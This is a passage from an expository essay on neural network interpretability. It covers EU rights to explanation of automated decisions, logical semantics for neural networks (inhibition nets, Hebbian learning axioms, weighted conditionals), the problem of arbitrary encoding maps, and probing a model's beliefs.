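Testing only helps if it matches how people will use the system. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was correct for the patients in the data, because hospitals had treated those with asthma more aggressively. The model could pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needed treatment. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably notice the problem. A trial in which the model chose the treatment might also reveal it, but only after patients had been harmed. But a readable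 model only helps here if its reader knows how hospitals treat asthma.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes the widespread view that there is an important black-box problem. It argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness, and should consider other ways of achieving that. The re-arrest study supports this up to a point. It measured how often COMPAS made each kind of error for black and white people without needing to know the formula. But those error rates couldn't show whether COMPAS used race. So whether the opacity matters depends on which of these someone needs to know.

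### What EU law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, but the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

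A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what information the company had to give her. The expert said this included the data about her, the mathematical formula behind the score and the value the company had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It said that a company can't satisfy this right merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company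 from explaining it either.

By this standard, "at least two of the three" would presumably be an acceptable explanation of the loan neuron, while an exact formula with thousands of alternatives would not. Rudin complained in 2018 that EU law did not clearly require explanations to be faithful to the model, and *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* repeats the complaint about data protection law in 2026. Because the judgment includes the words "actually applied", a company now has a weak defence if it gives a plausible account of a procedure it did not use. But the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness.

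It did suggest that the Vienna court could accept, as a sufficient explanation, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could rerun the neuron with the employment input changed, then tell its rejected applicant, "With a job, you would have got the loan." The same method works on a network of any size, so a company might meet its legal duty without translating anything into logic.

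Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would alter the result may differ from person to person. This applicant would also have got the loan with a clean record, but that is little help to someone who has already defaulted.

The judgment also requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. EU countries can't have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure, as Austria did.

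Article 86 of the EU's newer AI Act also lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right could cover a neural network that a bank uses to decide on loans.

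It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, kept that as the Act's general start date, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. But the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so a rejected borrower may have trouble relying on it before then. The GDPR right already applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means.

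## How can a neural network be given a logical semantics?

A bank can tell an applicant what would have changed a decision without translating its network into logic, but a translation could also let people work out general facts about the network without trying inputs one by one. McCulloch and Pitts gave every neuron its own formula, but this helps little when most neurons have no meaningful name. Another approach, begun in 1991, starts with statements people already understand, such as "it is a bird", and assigns each one a set of neurons. The way activity spreads between these sets then determines which formulas are true of the network, and the rule for determining this is a logical semantics.

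### Sets of neurons and spreading activity

Kisby and colleagues set out the approach for networks whose neurons are either on or off and whose connections form no loops. A state of such a network is the set of neurons that are on. A network with three neurons therefore has eight states, from the empty set to all three.

Forward propagation begins with an input state S. The neurons in S stay on throughout. Every other neuron switches on if its weighted sum reaches the threshold. Prop(S) is the state of the network once no neuron changes. Because the network has no loops, checking each neuron once, layer by layer, is enough to find Prop(S).

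Each formula φ also has a set of neurons, written φ. People choose the sets for the atoms in advance. "Pink", for example, could stand for a dozen neurons that together represent the colour. This choice is the encoding map, and every later result depends on it. The conditional "if φ, then normally ψ", written φ ⇒ ψ, has the following truth condition, where ⊇ means "contains":

N satisfies φ ⇒ ψ if and only if Prop(φ) ⊇ ψ

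To test the conditional on a network N, one switches on exactly the neurons for φ, lets the activity spread, and checks whether all the neurons for ψ are on at the end. If φ describes an input and ψ is a category, the conditional means that the network classifies that input as ψ.

### Birds fly, but penguins don't

Suppose a network has three neurons, "penguin", "bird" and "flies", and each stands for the atom of the same name. The threshold is 1. The connections from penguin to bird and from bird to flies have weight 1, and the connection from penguin to flies has weight −1.

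| Input | Sum at "bird" | Sum at "flies" | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | already on | 1 | bird, flies |
| penguin | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | penguin, bird |
| penguin and bird | already on | 1 − 1 = 0 | penguin, bird |

When "bird" is the only input, "flies" comes on, so "birds normally fly" is true of this network. When "penguin" is the only input, "bird" comes on but "flies" stays off, so "penguins are normally birds" is true and "penguins normally fly" is false.

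The network's conditionals are nonmonotonic, which means that more information can defeat them. In propositional logic, by contrast, if "bird" entailed "flies", then "penguin and bird" would entail it too, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The network's conditionals also can't be chained safely, since penguins are normally birds and birds normally fly, but penguins don't. Negative weights make these exceptions possible, because if every weight were zero or more, switching on extra neurons could never turn another one off.

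### From simulations to a theorem

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, gave the first definition of this kind. They allowed neurons to be partly active and defined a piece of information as a pattern of minimum activity levels. They held the input pattern in place until the network settled. Another pattern counted as a conclusion if every neuron was then at least as active as that pattern required.

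Balkenius and Gärdenfors compared these inferences with principles that logicians had proposed for reasoning with "normally". One important principle, cumulativity, says that adding a conclusion to the premises should not change which conclusions follow. They thought almost all networks satisfied it, but they found one that didn't. Two of its neurons, L and R, excite each other, so each normally implies the other. L also excites a neuron X, R excites a neuron Y, and X and Y strongly inhibit each other. If the input is L, X turns on before the signal from R can reach Y, and X then keeps Y off. If the input is R, Y turns on first and keeps X off. So L and R normally imply each other but lead to different conclusions, purely because of timing.

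In computer simulations, Balkenius and Gärdenfors changed how neurons combine their inputs, so that excitation has less effect as a neuron nears full activity. The four neurons then settled into the same state from either L or R. Balkenius and Gärdenfors found that all the networks they simulated with this rule were cumulative, but had no proof that every network with this rule would be cumulative.

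In 2001, Hannes Leitgeb supplied a proof for a simpler class of networks. Their neurons are on or off, their connections form no loops, and instead of negative weights they have neurons that block connections between other neurons. Leitgeb showed that these "inhibition nets" can reproduce the behaviour of any loop-free network of on/off neurons with fixed weights. The theorem is that their conditionals obey exactly the loop-cumulative laws, which Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor had studied in 1990. Schultz Kisby (2024), in *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning*, lists six of them:

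| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A normally implies A. |
| Left equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent, they have the same normal consequences. |
| Right weakening | If A normally implies B, and B strictly implies C, then A normally implies C. |
| Cautious cut | If A normally implies B, and "A and B" normally implies C, then A normally implies C. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If A normally implies B and also normally implies C, then "A and B" normally implies C. |
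| Loop | If A normally implies B, B normally implies C, and so on until the last statement normally implies A, then each statement normally implies all the others. |

Propagation satisfies reflexivity because input neurons stay on. It satisfies left equivalence because equivalent formulas have the same set of neurons, and right weakening because a weaker statement's neurons are all among those of a stronger one. Cautious cut and cautious monotonicity hold because adding B to the input doesn't change the final state if A would have switched on B's neurons anyway.

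The Loop rule depends on the network's wiring having no cycles. The rule concerns a circle of statements in which each normally implies the next. A first-layer neuron is on at the end only if it was in the input, so each statement's first-layer neurons must include those of the next statement. Since the statements form a circle, their first-layer neurons must all be the same. When all the layers before a given layer end up the same for every statement, each neuron in that layer receives the same sum whichever statement was the input. If the sum reaches the threshold, the neuron is on in every case. If it doesn't, the neuron can be on only if it was in the input, and the first-layer argument applies again. The final states are therefore identical.

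The list doesn't include reasoning by cases, the rule that if A normally implies C and B normally implies C, then "A or B" normally implies C too. The rule seems obvious. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug for either of two infections doesn't need to find out which one a patient has. But Balkenius and Gärdenfors built a small network that breaks it. A consists of neurons 1 and 2, B consists of neurons 2 and 3, and "A or B" consists of the neuron they share, neuron 2. Neurons 1 and 3 each excite C strongly enough to outweigh inhibition from neuron 2, but neuron 2 alone only inhibits C, so "A or B" doesn't normally imply C. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb restores reasoning by cases by restricting how the neurons can influence one another.

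### Building a network from its conditionals

Leitgeb's theorem shows that the laws are sound, meaning that they hold in every network of the class. It also shows that they are complete, meaning that for any consistent collection of conditionals closed under the laws, a network can be built that satisfies exactly those conditionals.

The proofs build such networks from the models of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, which rank situations by how normal they are. "Birds normally fly" is true in such a model if birds fly in all the most normal situations that contain them. Leitgeb gives each situation a neuron, which is on when the situation has been ruled out. The input "bird" switches on the neurons for all situations without birds. Any other neuron then switches on if a more normal situation is still possible. Only the neurons for the most normal situations with birds stay off.

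An example with two situations shows how this works. The more normal one contains a flying bird that isn't a penguin, and the other contains a penguin that can't fly. The input "bird" rules out neither directly. Because the flying bird remains possible, the neuron for the penguin comes on, and the conclusion is "flies". The input "penguin" rules out the flying bird. That leaves no situation more normal than the penguin's, so the neuron for the penguin stays off and the conclusion is "doesn't fly".

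This construction also explains why Leitgeb assigns "A and B" the union of the two sets of neurons, although logicians normally use the intersection. A stronger statement rules out more situations, so it should switch on more neurons. The union also makes sense if neurons detect features. If one neuron responds to red things and another to large things, a large red object activates both. Leitgeb is less confident about "or" and "not", and admits choosing their definitions mainly to make the theorems work.

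The later papers differ on this convention. *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) also uses the union, but their 2024 paper uses the intersection. In the penguin network, the intersection for "penguin and bird" is empty. Taken literally, the 2024 paper's definition of "typically" also tests whether the neurons outside φ activate all those outside ψ. By that test, "penguins are normally birds" would be false of the penguin network, because "bird" and "flies" together don't activate "penguin". Replacing every set with its complement (the neurons outside it) makes the definitions fit the truth condition again and turns intersections into unions. The problem doesn't affect the paper's main equation about learning, because that equation concerns sets of neurons directly.

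### Learning until nothing changes

Leitgeb's theorem applies to a network with fixed weights. Conditionals that are true of a network may become false after more training, and Kisby and colleagues wanted a logic that could track the change. They chose one of the simplest learning rules, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949 and often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together".

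To learn φ, the network propagates the input φ. If the neurons at both ends of a connection are then on, the connection's weight increases by a fixed amount, the learning rate. All other weights stay the same. The rule doesn't require comparing the network's output with a correct answer.

Repeating this update makes the weights grow without limit, but eventually the increases stop affecting which neurons come on. Kisby and colleagues call this the fixed point. They give a number of repetitions that is always enough to reach it:

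repetitions = (threshold − number of neurons × lowest negative sum) / learning rate

The lowest negative sum is the most inhibition any one neuron can receive. The result is rounded up and is never less than 1.

In the penguin network, the lowest negative sum is −1, from the connection between "penguin" and "flies". With a learning rate of 1, the formula gives (1 − 3 × (−1)) / 1 = 4 repetitions. Learning "bird" activates "bird" and "flies", so only the connection between them gets stronger, and its weight rises from 1 to 5. If the input is now "penguin", the sum at "flies" is 5 − 1 = 4. This is above the threshold, so "penguins normally fly" has become true. The formula gives more repetitions than this example needs, because a single one would have raised the sum to 1, which is enough.

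In *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning*, a poster by Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, a network makes the same mistake after repeated exposure to puffins, which share enough features with penguins to cause it. Hebbian learning can also correct a mistake. In the 2022 paper, a network initially classifies both birds and penguins as flying. It is then shown an orca, a zebra and a panda, which are black and white like penguins. This raises the weight from the "black and white" input to a hidden neuron from −2 to 1. A penguin now activates that neuron, which cancels the signal to "flies", but the network still classifies birds in general as flying.

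### Reducing learning to the original network

Kisby and colleagues proved that nobody has to carry out this training to find its result. Suppose a network learns A until the fixed point, and then receives the input B. Its final state is

new Prop(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B))))

Everything on the right refers to the network before it learned anything. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. Reach(S) contains S and every neuron that one can get to from S by following connections, whatever their weights. For a penguin network that has learned "bird", the calculation goes as follows:

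1. "Bird" originally activates {bird, flies}, and "penguin" activates {penguin, bird}.
2. These sets have "bird" in common.
3. From "bird", one can reach {bird, flies}, and both neurons are in the set that "bird" activates.
4. Adding them to the input gives {penguin, bird, flies}. All three neurons are on, so the penguin flies.

If the two original sets do not overlap, learning A has no effect on B. Learning "penguin" would also not change the network's conclusion that penguins don't fly, because it strengthens only the connection from penguin to bird.

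More generally, the equation implies that learning a category to the fixed point removes all its exceptions. Suppose penguins are normally birds, so that "penguin" activates all the neurons for "bird", and suppose no neuron activates without some active input. Everything that "bird" activates can then be reached from the neurons that the two inputs share, so after the network learns "bird", "penguin" will activate all of it. If birds normally fly, penguins will too, whatever weights a network in this class has.

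To turn the equation into logic, Kisby and colleagues write [φ]ψ for "after learning φ, ψ holds". Their reduction axioms move [φ] inwards through a formula until it disappears. Learning doesn't change which neurons an atom stands for, so [φ]p is equivalent to p. "After learning φ, not ψ" is equivalent to "not (after learning φ, ψ)", and [φ] also passes through "and". It passes through K, the operator they use for reachability and read as "knows", because learning adds no connections. Only T, "typically", needs a complicated axiom:

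[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ)))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "is equivalent to". The paper interprets the axiom to mean that the network's expectations about ψ change only through what it already expected about φ and ψ. The paper calls such a change a plausibility upgrade, a revision of what counts as most plausible. It describes its own explanation of the axiom as "a mouthful", and the bird and penguin calculation is much easier to follow.

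Kisby and colleagues checked the proofs of their main theorem and its major lemmas in Lean. They describe the result as the first completeness theorem for any way of training a neural network. But the completeness is relative to a base logic, which covers propagation and reachability without learning. If the axioms for the base logic are complete, adding the reduction axioms gives a complete logic of this kind of learning. Kisby and colleagues don't prove that their base axioms are complete. Leitgeb's theorem covers propagation alone, and logicians have complete axioms for reachability alone, but the two interact. For instance, activity can spread only to reachable neurons. They can express this as an axiom, but they don't know whether others are also missing.

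They hope to use the logic to build networks with guarantees about future learning, for example that a network will classify ψ as ρ both before and after it learns φ. The penguin example shows that some such guarantees are impossible.

### Partly active neurons and weighted conditionals

*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) ranks inputs by how active they make a neuron, which gives more information than whether the neuron is on or off. Suppose one photograph produces an activity of 0.9 at the "horse" neuron and 0.2 at the "zebra" neuron, while a second produces 0.6 and 0.7. The first photograph is the more typical horse, and the second is the more typical zebra. Every neuron, including the hidden ones, provides its own ranking in this way.

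"Typical horses have manes" is then true if the inputs that rank highest for "horse" all count as having manes. In the simplest version, an input belongs to a category if it activates the category's neuron at all, but one could also require activity above 0.5. Because this method compares a finite collection of actual inputs, a different collection could make different conditionals true. In Leitgeb's semantics, one instead switches on the neurons for "horse" and observes the result.

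Answering questions about combined categories requires a combined ranking. Suppose Tom is a more typical student than Bob, but Bob is a more typical employee. Giordano and colleagues rank one individual above another overall only if it ranks higher for at least one category and no lower for any, so neither Tom nor Bob ranks above the other.

They also translate a network's weights into conditionals. In their example, typical birds have wings (+50), have feathers (+50) and fly (+20), while typical penguins are black (+50), are grey (+10) and fly (−70). An animal's score for a category is the sum of the weights of the properties it has. A black penguin that doesn't fly scores 50 as a penguin, and one that flies scores −20. A property that is only partly true of the animal contributes a proportional share of its weight.

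To get such conditionals from a network, they turn a connection from neuron j to neuron k with weight w into "typical k are j" with weight w, so the conditional runs in the opposite direction to the connection. In the penguin network, the connection from bird to flies becomes "typical flyers are birds" with weight 1, and the connection from penguin to flies becomes "typical flyers are penguins" with weight −1. Leitgeb's semantics instead gives "birds normally fly" for the same network.

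Giordano and Theseider Dupré introduced this construction in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020). The translation is correct only if ranking inputs by activity gives the same order as ranking them by score. The score is the weighted sum the neuron computes, so the orders match whenever a higher sum always produces more activity. The theorem also requires the activity to be above 0 and at most 1. The sigmoid function, a widely used S-shaped curve, meets both conditions. A threshold neuron doesn't, because sums of 1 and 4 both switch it fully on. ReLU, another common function, also fails because it gives 0 for every negative sum.

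Leitgeb would probably object to this reading of the weights. In his nets, general beliefs such as "birds fly" belong to the wiring as a whole, and it is usually "impossible to read any content into a single connection". Giordano and colleagues do give every connection a content, but only as one weighted reason among many, so what is true of typical flyers still depends on all the connections into "flies".

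### Loops, missing connections and backpropagation

The learning theorem of Kisby and colleagues assumes on/off neurons, no loops, a connection from each neuron to every neuron in all later layers, and Hebbian learning. Few networks in use meet all these conditions. Researchers have relaxed several of them, but usually for networks that have finished learning.

Leitgeb allows networks with loops when each input that stands for a formula leads to a single stable state, whatever state the network was in before. The logic then loses the Loop law but keeps the other five. Some networks with loops never settle. In one of Leitgeb's examples, two neurons keep switching on and off together for as long as the input lasts, so the network has no final state from which to read a conclusion. Giordano and colleagues also allow loops if every input they consider leads to a stationary state. In *Nonmonotonic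 Inferences and Neural Networks* (2004), Blutner works with Hopfield networks, whose connections run in both directions, and treats symbols as a high-level description of what such networks do.

The requirement for connections between all layers is harder to remove, and Kisby and colleagues don't expect dropping it to be easy. Hebbian learning can strengthen a connection but can't create one. The proof relies on repeated learning making one active neuron activate another, but this might never happen if the two were in different layers with no direct connection. In most practical networks, neurons connect only to the next layer. Adding the missing connections with weight zero wouldn't change the network's current behavior, but learning could then strengthen them.

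Recent definitions cover more realistic neurons. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines "if φ then ψ" rules for networks with real-valued inputs and ReLU neurons, where φ describes a set of inputs and ψ describes a set of outputs. d'Avila Garcez and Odense map each network state to a set of logical interpretations, and their definition also covers networks with loops. Neither definition gives axioms for what a network will infer after more training.

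The largest gap is backpropagation, the method that trains most modern networks. It works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust each weight, while a Hebbian update depends only on the two neurons a connection joins. Kisby and colleagues left the logic of backpropagation as an open question in 2024. *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation* (Hornischer, 2024) proposes treating backpropagation as a dynamical system, in which each batch of data turns one set of weights into another, and giving such systems a logic like those for computer programs.

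In *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, Leuştean and Macovei (2025) write the training itself as a logical derivation. Their logic has truth values from 0 to 1, so it can represent partly active neurons. In a small example, the inputs are 0.2 and 0.3, the target output is 0.8 and the permitted error is 0.1. One axiom passes the values from layer to layer until the network produces an output of about 0.62. Because the error is too large, another axiom updates the weights and the process starts again. When the error is small enough, a further axiom stops the training.

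Leuştean and Macovei implemented this system in Lean, but the update function printed in their paper changes only the neurons' biases (the constants added to their sums), not the weights, so it does not fully implement the backpropagation in their equations. Unlike the reduction axioms, their derivation records every training step, and finding out what the network will infer after training still requires working through all of them.

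## Does a logical semantics show what a trained network infers?

People chose which neuron stood for "bird" in the penguin network. Anyone who wants to know which formulas are true of a trained network must also choose an encoding map, and the answer may depend more on that choice than on the network.

*A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) separates this choice from the rest of the translation. Its encoding map assigns a set of interpretations to each state of a network. The result depends only on the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to. An aggregation function, normally union or intersection, combines the interpretations of those states into one set, M(N).

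A knowledge base L is a set of formulas, and M(L) is the set of interpretations that make all of them true. The framework then defines two relations between a network N and L:

- N is a neural model of L if M(N) is not empty and lies entirely within M(L).
- N is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, L entails exactly the formulas that are true throughout M(N).

One of their examples has two neurons. Each has a constant input of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1 and a connection to the other with weight −1.5. A neuron switches on when its total input is 0 or more. Under the encoding map, the first neuron represents the atom A and the second represents B.

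| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| both off | both on |
| only A on | both on |
| only B on | both on |
| both on | both off |

Whatever state it starts in, the network ends up alternating between A and B both on and both off. The union of those two interpretations gives a semantic encoding of "A if and only if B". The network is also a neural model of "if A then B", but it doesn't encode that formula, because "if B then A" is also true in both states and "if A then B" doesn't entail it. Intersection would be the wrong choice because no interpretation makes A both true and false.

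Intersection is useful when each state determines the truth of only some atoms. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network that receives two images of handwritten digits and outputs whether the first digit is smaller. One run determines the truth of one atom, about those two images, and leaves the atoms about all other pairs undetermined. Intersecting the results for all possible pairs leaves a single interpretation that gives each of these atoms a truth value.

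This semantics describes what the network concludes but not how. States that differ only in hidden neurons must have the same interpretations, so a network that recognises both digits and compares them has the same semantics as one that looks up each pair in a table. Every consequence of the knowledge base also counts as true of the network, including those the network never computes.

### A wall that runs WordStar

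If any encoding map is allowed, any network encodes any consistent knowledge base. If the map assigns M(L) to every state of the network, then M(N) equals M(L) whichever states the network settles into, because the union or intersection of identical sets is the same set. The network is therefore a semantic encoding of L, whatever its weights. With such a map, the two-neuron network encodes "A and not B", although it never settles with only A on.

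Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what makes a brain a computer. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his theorem, which covers automata without input and output. In a better-known example, John Searle said that the wall behind him runs WordStar, an early word processor, under some description. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call the problem of arbitrary encoding maps the Wordstar problem after Searle's example.

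*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sets out the natural reply that a mapping must hold for other possible runs, not only for the one that happened. With enough patience, someone could match the wall's molecules to an evening's typing after the fact, but the mapping wouldn't give the right letter if the typist had pressed a different key.

### Which encoding maps should count?

The strictest common restriction is neurons-as-atoms, under which each atom's truth depends on one neuron of its own. This rules out the map that assigns M(L) to everything, but it leaves some freedom. d'Avila Garcez and Odense cite a simple network that computes either "or" or "and", depending on how one groups its states. A single neuron that switches on when at least one of its two inputs is on shows how this can happen. If "on" means true, the neuron computes "or". If "on" means false for both the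 inputs and the output, the output is false whenever at least one input is false, so the neuron computes "and". The bank's loan neuron happens to compute "at least two of the three" under both readings.

This ambiguity does little harm at the inputs and outputs, where people already know that "on" means a dark pixel or an approved loan. They have no such outside knowledge to check what "on" means for a hidden neuron.

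Neurons-as-atoms is also too strict for many purposes. A knowledge base with a thousand atoms needs at least a thousand neurons, and one about infinitely many individuals can't fit into any network. The usual alternative, distributed atoms, uses some neurons to identify an atom and others to represent its truth value. In the digit network, for example, the pixels identify a pair of images, and the output indicates whether the first digit is smaller. But the resulting knowledge base is close to a list of the network's inputs and outputs, so it is faithful but doesn't explain much.

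Odense and d'Avila Garcez mention further restrictions on encoding maps. A map could be continuous, so that a small change in the network's state makes only a small change in the interpretation, or monotonic, so that truth values never fall as the network updates. They leave these conditions optional because the right ones depend on the logic and the network.

Their later survey uses another idea from the philosophy of mind, that a computation is a good description of a brain if carrying it out helps the organism. WordStar fails this test because running it would not help any animal. Similarly, d'Avila Garcez and Odense are interested in encodings that affect how well a network learns its data, though they concede that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this. The standard is sensible for engineers who want to build knowledge into a network before training, but it is less suitable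 for interpreting a trained network, because a formula can fit the data very well while the network relies on something else.

### Changing a hidden state

The reply about other possible runs suggests a more direct test. Researchers can change a hidden state and see whether the output changes as their reading of that state predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. The requirement is roughly

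translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after (translation of the change)

Researchers must get the same answer whether they change the network and then translate the result, or translate the change and then make it in the algorithm.

Their example is a circuit with four yes/no inputs. One part checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks whether the last two are equal, and the output indicates whether these checks agree. In a corresponding network, one hidden neuron receives the first input minus the second, another receives the second minus the first, and negative values become zero. The two neurons therefore have equal values exactly when the first two inputs are equal, and the encoding map translates this equality as "the first pair matches".

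Suppose all four inputs are 0, so both pairs match and the circuit outputs "yes". A researcher then gives those two hidden neurons the values they would have if the first pair differed. According to the circuit, the output should change to "no". If the network's output matches the circuit's for every such swap, the hidden neurons have the role in the calculation that the formula gives them. This is much better evidence than a correlation, and unlike the semantics of the digit network, it is about how the network reaches its answer.

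It still leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the map. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and never checks the last pair separately. Combining two of its variables translates it without loss into the first circuit, which does check that pair separately. They conclude that the best way to study such choices is to look at how well they support prediction and generalisation.

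Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, with every change to the network's hidden states having the effect the algorithm predicts. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different hidden states. Fixing the meaning of the inputs and outputs doesn't prevent this, because a hidden state that still distinguishes every input contains enough information for the map to compute the algorithm's intermediate steps itself.

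Sutter and colleagues also tested this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the correct next word is "Anna". They trained complex maps between the models' hidden states and an algorithm for this task, and the maps predicted the effects of swapping hidden states with 100% accuracy. On a version of the equal-pairs task, maps for random networks exceeded 80% accuracy. Any result like this for a trained network therefore needs a comparison with an untrained one.

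The problem disappears if the maps must be linear, meaning that they compute each variable as a fixed weighted combination of neurons. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which linear maps would miss. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the simplicity of the map may be informative about the network, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade simplicity off against accuracy.

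### Beliefs, goals and thought logs

An encoding map might show that a network's hidden states stand for "members of this group are often denied loans", but it wouldn't show whether the network uses this proposition as information about the world or as a goal. Chalmers (2025) uses this example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that interpreters also need to know a system's attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and degree of confidence.

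Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log may be impossible because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes. A logical semantics doesn't distinguish active attitudes from inactive ones, so it can describe what follows from a network's states without showing which inferences the network makes.

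Existing methods can produce small parts of such a log. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the network's activity. The probes could detect whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers altered the activity to indicate a white tile instead, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Feng and colleagues went further towards logic by using separate probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can produce atoms such as "Greg lives in Italy".

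An atom found in this way doesn't necessarily behave like an atom in logic. Other researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". In logic, the statement that the tower is in Rome would support both answers.

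*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe that had similar trouble with negation. The probe seemed to detect whether a model represented statements as true, but its makers had trained it on affirmative statements, and it failed on negated ones. Later work found more general signals, including one direction in the model's activity that tracks truth and another that depends on whether the statement is negated. So the first probe had a bad encoding map, but its failure doesn't show that the model had no representation of truth.

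Friedman and Duede also object more broadly that researchers tend to look for concepts they already have. In Othello, for example, describing squares as "mine" and "yours" gives very different results from describing them as "black" and "white". Probes also can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance, which means relying on a claim for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. We can tell these apart in people by watching whether they stop relying on the claim when the stakes change. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study models' behaviour in many settings before assigning beliefs to their internal states.

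*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an older worry from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain an agent's behaviour equally well. A thought log would then partly record the interpreter's choices. Chalmers can use more evidence than Davidson allowed, because researchers can inspect a network's weights and activity as well as its behaviour. That helps, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even complete access doesn't settle the interpretation unless something restricts the map.

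Chalmers proposes looking for those restrictions in theories of mental content. On most of these theories, a state represents cats partly because cats normally cause it and partly because it makes the system act in ways that concern cats. The Othello experiment tested both conditions. No existing theory is complete, but these conditions exclude Searle's wall.

### Theorems about classes of networks

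A theorem about a whole class of networks avoids some of these difficulties, but it may reveal little about any one network. Many classifiers end with a step that selects the single most active label. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, these classifiers satisfy the formula "exactly one label is true" whatever their weights. The formula is a correct semantics for all of them, including one with random weights.

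Their survey also lists several equivalences between networks and logics, in which every network in a class corresponds to a knowledge base and every knowledge base to a network. Hopfield networks, which settle into states of low "energy", have this relationship with penalty logic. Each formula in penalty logic has a weight, and an interpretation's penalty is the total weight of the formulas it makes false. The interpretations with the lowest penalty count as the models. According to the survey, even a proof that a translation exists doesn't always show how to carry it out.

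The survey lists two more recent results as equivalences, but the original theorems are weaker. One is about graph neural networks, which process things, such as users of a social network, and the links between them. Each layer updates a user's numbers from those of the users they are linked to. Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that networks that can also combine information from the whole graph at each layer can express every property in two-variable logic with counting, for example "follows at least three spammers".

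The theorem guarantees that each formula of this kind has a network that computes it, but not that a trained network computes any such formula. A graph network can check whether a user follows more spammers than non-spammers, which no formula of first-order logic can express for graphs of every size. Barceló and colleagues left open whether two-variable logic with counting covers all the first-order properties these networks can compute. In *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved that it doesn't.

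For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the theorem runs in the other direction, from network to formula. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that first-order logic with an added "for most" quantifier can express any transformer classifier whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of its input. They didn't prove that every such formula has a matching transformer. Yang, Chiang and Angluin later proved an exact match with a logic of time, but only for idealised transformers in which each attention step draws on a single position.

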